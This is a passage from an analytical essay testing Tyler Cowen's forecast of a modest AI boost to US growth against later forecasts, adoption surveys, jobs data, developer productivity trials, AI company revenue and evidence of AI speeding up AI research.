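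Patel objected that a farmer in 2000 BC could have made the same case against the Industrial Revolution, and that China grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen agreed that growth can speed up but said that this takes a long time, and that even during the Industrial Revolution growth was typically about 1.5 per cent. He said China had started from an income of about $200 a head. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying rich ones, but the United States has no country to copy.

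The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz (2025) in *On not feeling the AGI*, answers that strong AGI would raise what is technically possible so far that even rich countries would resemble developing ones, with much catching up to do. Hammond thought that world output could then grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year for a while, if factories were also producing robots at scale. The historical record cannot settle the matter, because no earlier invention could do most of a person's mental work, but it does put the burden of proof on those who expect a break from past patterns.

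### What half a point adds up to

Cowen estimated that AI would add half a percentage point to annual economic growth, a figure he called "very much a guess" and did not derive from the other arguments. He wrote that the extra growth would compound and make the world very different in a few decades, although most people would not notice much from one year to the next.

| | Growth of 2% | Growth of 2.5% | Difference |
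|---|---|---|---|
| Size after 30 years (today = 1) | 1.81 | 2.10 | 16% |
| Size after 50 years (today = 1) | 2.69 | 3.44 | 28% |

After 30 years the faster economy would be about seven years ahead of the slower one. This is worth having, but "very different" is an exaggeration if it refers to income. Most of the change over those 30 years would come from the ordinary 2 per cent growth. Cowen could fairly reply that GDP misses much of what matters, and that people who live longer because of new drugs live in a different world even if they are only 16 per cent richer. But that difference would come from the drugs rather than from compounding growth.

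### A similar forecast without AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor reached much the same view of the economy as Cowen shortly after o3's release, in the AI as Normal Technology essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that AI affects the economy only as firms adopt it, and that adoption takes decades because firms must build products, train workers and reorganise, and governments must write new rules. They also think the weakest sector will limit long-run growth. They write that new findings are not the bottleneck in science, which is close to Cowen's point about drug ideas.

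They disagree with him about the AGI label. They deny that any threshold of ability matters, so they think a company's declaration of AGI shouldn't change anyone's plans. If they are right, Cowen's forecast of slow economic change neither depends on his claim about o3 nor supports it.

The two accounts also differ on how good the models are. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that o3 could handle only tasks in which errors do little harm, and that a system built like it could not learn new skills from experience. Cowen expressed no such reservations in his February post, but he later moved towards their view. In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off*, he quoted an essay in which Patel described spending over a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for producing his podcast. Patel's main complaint was that the models do not improve with practice as an employee does, and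 Cowen wrote that he agreed. Better models could remove that obstacle to fast change, but not the faculty meetings and drug regulators on his original list.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

The most serious objection to Cowen's forecast is that he treats the bottlenecks as fixed while AI becomes capable of working on them. In the formula above, if AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work instead of half, the ceiling on output rises from two times to ten times. Mowshowitz argues that claims about the limits of intelligence are nearly always a "Skill Issue", at least over a decade or more. A sufficiently capable AI would find ways to run fewer physical experiments, design better robots and help people make better decisions. He is writing about superintelligence, which o3 was not, but Cowen's forecast covers decades in which much stronger models could appear.

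AI research is the most likely route to explosive growth. If AI systems improve their successors, those successors may be able to do work that now depends on people, and the extra output can pay for more chips and AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively ruled it out. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks.

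That result depends on what Epoch left out of its model. Mowshowitz, who finds very high growth plausible, worries that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social friction. One of his readers added that it treats everything people consume as a single good, which rules out the cost disease by assumption. The model can show that growth might explode without Cowen's obstacles, but it can't show that AI would overcome them.

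Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* quotes Cowen as saying that as AI gets stronger, an economy is limited more by its other weaknesses, including energy, regulation, "human stupidity" and slow institutions. When Patel suggested that AI would write the best reports the drug regulator had ever seen, Cowen replied that clinical trials would still come at the end. He also expected opposition to grow once people saw AI changing the world they had raised their children in.

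This answer is persuasive where the obstacle is a decision that people are entitled to make. Even if an AI writes a flawless drug application, it cannot make a legislature shorten the trials. The answer is much less persuasive for work that people do slowly only because no machine can yet do it, such as wiring a building. Cowen told Patel that he had no prediction about how the political fight would go, which is a good reason to treat the half-point estimate as uncertain.

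### Other forecasts

Other people who take bottlenecks seriously have predicted faster growth. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Cowen in March 2025 that he expected US growth of 3 to 5 per cent in ten years, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). Clark thought that the fast-growing part of the economy would start small, and that AI would run into thousands of minor problems in the physical world. He mentioned a recent paper on robot hands whose best success rate was 60 per cent, which he considered too low for a robot that might hold his baby. Cowen repeated his half-point estimate but gave 5 per cent as his upper bound, matching the top of Clark's range. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects persistent bottlenecks but still predicts an extra 1.5 to 2.5 points a year.

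In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue that it probably will not, but their baseline is also well above Cowen's estimate. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years, though they stress that this is not a forecast. They concede that a textbook growth model can easily produce explosive growth, because machines that replace labour remove the shortage of workers. In practice, they argue, AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy and automate research too, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods. They are responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent.

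Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most detailed version of the bottleneck argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that the economy needs every task and that tasks substitute poorly for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and it is zero when tasks must come in fixed proportions. If AI supplied a share s of tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of (1 − s) to the power −σ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.2 and s at one half, output would rise by 19 per cent. Jones gives the same figure for replacing all cognitive labour, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2026). The gain is much smaller than the doubling in the earlier example because here nobody moves from the automated tasks to the others.

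Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth does not reach 2.5 per cent until 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. Cowen's forecast falls between these two scenarios, far below the faster one.

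| Forecaster | Annual growth | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cowen | about 2.5% | no end date |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 2.5% | by 2075 |
| Clark | 3–5% | around 2035 |
| Ball | 1.5–2.5 points extra | about 20 years from the late 2020s |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | next 10–15 years |
| Amodei | 10–15% | what AI could bring |
| Jones and Tonetti, computing pattern | explosive | infinite income around 2060 |

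Critics of the Jones and Tonetti model say that even its fast scenario is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model help all tasks at once, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't separately account for AI that improves AI. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting robots to match a typical human at general labour by about 2030. Most of the disagreement is about that date. If such robots arrive by then, the slow tasks will no longer depend on humans, and Cowen's main bottleneck will disappear.

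### The forecast in May 2026

As the models improved, Cowen kept his forecast that AI would lift US growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. He repeated it in a speech in New York on 21 May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. He estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of GDP, in government, higher education, healthcare and non-profits, would be "very slow to adjust".

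Those slow sectors explain only part of the low figure. Even if they gained nothing from AI, the rest of the economy would need to grow just 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year faster to produce the extra half-point Cowen predicted. He was therefore also predicting a modest gain in the industries best placed to use AI, including software and finance, and the faculty meeting example does not explain why their gain would be modest.

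He told the audience that half a point would still be enough to bring the US national debt, then $39 trillion, to a manageable level. That would also depend on future deficits and on interest rates, which faster growth may push up. He expected working life to change more than GDP, and said virtually everyone would have a job radically different from the one they had expected. That is a much larger social change than his post on o3 had suggested.

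## What has happened to AI use, growth, jobs and share prices since

By late 2026, about twenty months after OpenAI released o3, a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the figure in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, an article about Goldman Sachs's regular tracker of AI use. In mid-2025 the same survey had put the share at around 9 per cent, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). The Census Bureau changed its question between those dates, so AI use grew by less than the two figures imply.

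### How many firms and workers use AI

Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began to ask about "any business function", which also covers work such as marketing and accounts. Reported use rose to about 18 per cent by the end of the year. In manufacturing, the new wording more than doubled reported use. Figures from before and after the change therefore cannot be compared to measure growth in AI use.

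| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census, old question) | about 6% (September 2024) | about 10% (September 2025) |
| Firms using AI in any function (Census, new question) | about 18% (December 2025) | 25% (late 2026) |
| Workers using generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | 31% (November 2024) | 41% (November 2025) |
| Employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 8% (mid-2025) | 16% (third quarter of 2026) |

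Under the new question, the share of US businesses using AI grew slowly at first, reaching only 19.8 per cent by 3 May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose by about five points in roughly seven months, finishing 2.3 points above what firms had predicted half a year earlier. At that pace, it would reach half some time in 2029. As Cowen expected, this is much faster than electricity spread. But a firm counts as a user if it used AI at all in the past fortnight, which is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

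The Census figure also gives every firm equal weight, and about 57 per cent of US firms have fewer than five employees. Large firms use AI more, so when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by employment, the share using AI around the end of 2025 rises from 18 to 32 per cent. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives found that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. In the same month, only 12 per cent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI every day. Cowen forecast that people would take a long time to learn to use AI properly, so daily use is the most relevant of these measures, and it is among the lowest.

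Daily use of AI doubled in a little over a year, according to Gallup. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. Frequent users told Gallup that they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they collaborated or in their mental effort.

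The gains are very uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Nine per cent said it saved them eight hours or more, and this group accounted for over half of the hours saved. Taking the lowest value in each range, the average saving was nearly one hour per worker per week, or a little over 2 per cent of a 40-hour week. If firms turned all of that time into extra output, the gain would already equal more than four years of Cowen's extra half-point of annual growth.

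There are two reasons to doubt that the time people say AI saves them has raised output. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as a trial of programmers found. And an hour saved on a report adds nothing to output if the report then waits a week for approval. McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before, even though use had risen. This is roughly what Cowen's account of slow organisations predicts.

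### Economic growth

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what most forecasters had expected. If o3 was AGI, this is evidence against the view that growth of 10 or 20 per cent would quickly follow AGI. It is only weak evidence for Cowen's estimate of an extra half-point of growth, because a change that small takes decades to detect.

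Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and each year is independent of the last. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. After two years, that is about one point, twice the size of a half-point effect. The effect would equal two standard errors only after 36 years, or after 16 years if the standard deviation were one point. Productivity statistics avoid some of the noise from changes in employment, but they also swing with the business cycle.

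Data centre construction makes the effect even harder to find. By Goldman's count, annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP. Spread over about four years, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, the same size as Cowen's forecast. So even if GDP growth did rise to 2.5 per cent, the cause could be firms buying computers rather than people becoming more productive by using them. Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising, so its contribution would fall to zero if spending levelled off.

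Subtracting the whole half-point would be wrong too, because the United States imports much of the hardware and imports do not count towards GDP. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, also objects to subtracting data-centre construction from growth and treating the remainder as what the economy would have done without AI. Some of the electricians and capital would have gone into housing or factories instead, so the boom's net contribution is smaller than its gross size, though the national accounts do not show by how much.

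### Jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend, according to a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The actual total was about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on the trend. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while it hardly changed elsewhere.

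The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because the decline began two years before o3 and only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. As late as September 2024, fewer than 6 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI may well have reduced hiring since then. The fall in entry-level postings is better evidence of this than the 1.5 million figure, because it compares industries that use AI more with those that use it less.

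Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out hiring freezes, and it relies on companies to give their real reasons. It also varies widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Using a model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is around 130,000 a year, out of roughly 160 million US payroll jobs.

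Some of the latest figures point the other way. Finance and professional services, two fields that AI supposedly threatens, led the rise in job openings in October 2026, as Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. Goldman expects little hiring or firing to continue through 2027, with larger job losses to AI after that, according to Cameron in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

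Slow change in total employment is consistent with Cowen's forecast. But he also told a New York audience in May that nearly everyone would end up in a radically different job from the one they had expected. That prediction cannot be tested with employment totals, because an accountant who now spends the day checking an AI's work, for example, is still counted as an accountant.

### Tests on real work

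In a trial METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

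Cowen dismissed the trial on TBPN that month, saying that it had only 16 data points and that the only participant with previous AI experience had become faster. The trial had 246 data points, because the researchers randomised tasks, not people. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. Cowen's objection is some reason not to generalise, because 16 people working on mature projects, with code they knew very well, cannot represent all programmers. The researchers also said that their result did not show AI to be useless in other settings. Even for this group the estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent slower.

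His point about experience was weaker. Of the developers, 93 per cent had used language models before, although only 44 per cent had used Cursor, the code editor that most of them worked with. One developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor got roughly 25 per cent faster. A second developer, who had slowed down, later told the researchers about underreporting more than 100 hours of Cursor experience. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) notes that including both brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to about zero. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, also said in a reply quoted by Willison that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience than these.

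Cowen added that AI had halved the time he spent preparing for podcasts. He may be right, but the developers got the same kind of estimate wrong. He was also rejecting a result that supported his own forecast, since AI that slows down skilled workers would be unlikely to cause rapid growth.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion times by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. The results probably understate the gain, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but that the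 trial could not show by how much. Cowen was probably right that AI would help programmers, at least with later tools, though his reason for rejecting the first trial was poor.

AI's ability to do whole projects has improved much faster than its use by firms has grown. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often reviewers judge the result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. A freelance project has a brief and a clear end, unlike most jobs, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of all work. But it rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of firms using AI rose by less than half in about a year. This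 difference is good evidence for Cowen's view that the pace of change depends on users rather than models.

### Share prices and revenue

US shares fell sharply on 16 April 2025, but o3 is very unlikely to have been the reason. The S&P 500 index lost about 2 per cent and the chipmaker Nvidia about 7 per cent. Nvidia had disclosed the evening before that new limits on exports to China would cost it up to $5.5 billion, and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, warned that day that tariffs would probably raise inflation and slow growth. A week earlier the index had risen more than 9 per cent in a day when Donald Trump paused many of his tariffs. Share prices that week were consistent with Cowen's prediction that securities prices would not react to o3, but they are a poor test of it because swings of that size would have hidden any effect.

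Three months later, Cowen cited share prices as evidence for slow change. He noted that Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, but most other companies traded at fairly normal multiples of their earnings. If investors had expected AI to transform the whole economy soon, he reasoned, they would have paid more for companies in general. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because investors might expect both rapid change and competition that passes the gains on to customers, or they might be wrong. Yglesias notes that people who worry about AI risk have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. High prices for AI companies therefore fit the views of both optimists and pessimists, and mainly count against the view that AI is a bubble.

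Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of the company's securities filing. At an annual rate, the increase is about $62 billion, or roughly 0.2 per cent of US GDP, and some of the money comes from abroad. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, so revenue is not an upper limit on its benefits.

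Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts growth in the combined revenue of leading AI companies (without Google's Gemini) at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in each of the next two years, it would equal about a fifth of US GDP, and Cowen's half-point growth forecast would be very hard to defend. For his forecast to hold, revenue growth must slow a great deal, and it has begun to. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 144 per cent in the second, though even 47 per cent a quarter compounds to almost fivefold a year.

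### Faster progress in AI itself

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd chose which forecasts to score, including his own, but the misses are too large and consistent for his choices to explain.

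These errors do not count directly against Cowen, who expected models to keep improving and thought the obstacles lay elsewhere. But they give reason to doubt the general habit of predicting that things will go on much as before, which his appeal to the 2 per cent trend relies on. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, was not far off. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, first put measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and later raised this to about 75 per cent.

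METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026, was a bigger challenge to his forecast. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI's contribution to the research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from continuing over the next year. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the feedback loop that growth models need for a fast take-off has at least begun.

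The estimate is uncertain. It relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and gaining twice as many points a year does not necessarily mean gaining twice as much useful ability. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

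Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees the result as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without much human help. Cowen's bottlenecks, such as drug trials, would still apply to much of what a superintelligent system could invent. But his forecast assumes that people will remain the weakest performers in most work. If Cotra's extrapolation proved even roughly right, that assumption would fail for any work done on a computer.

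### Why the data cannot isolate o3

None of these figures measures the effect of o3. The surveys cover AI in general, and the programmers in METR's first trial mostly used Anthropic's models. OpenAI released GPT-5 less than four months after o3, and far stronger models had followed by the time firms reported most of the growth in use. To measure o3's effect, researchers would have to compare firms that differed only in whether they had it. But OpenAI gave o3 to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team users on the first day and to Enterprise and Edu accounts a week later, so the gap was too short for such a comparison.

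This matters less for the forecast, which was about AI over decades, than for Cowen's suggestion that 16 April might be AGI day. There is some evidence that o3 belonged to an important class of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence that progress on three had sped up, driven by reasoning models. But o1 had brought reasoning models to market months earlier, so the speed-up is no reason to single out the day of o3's release.
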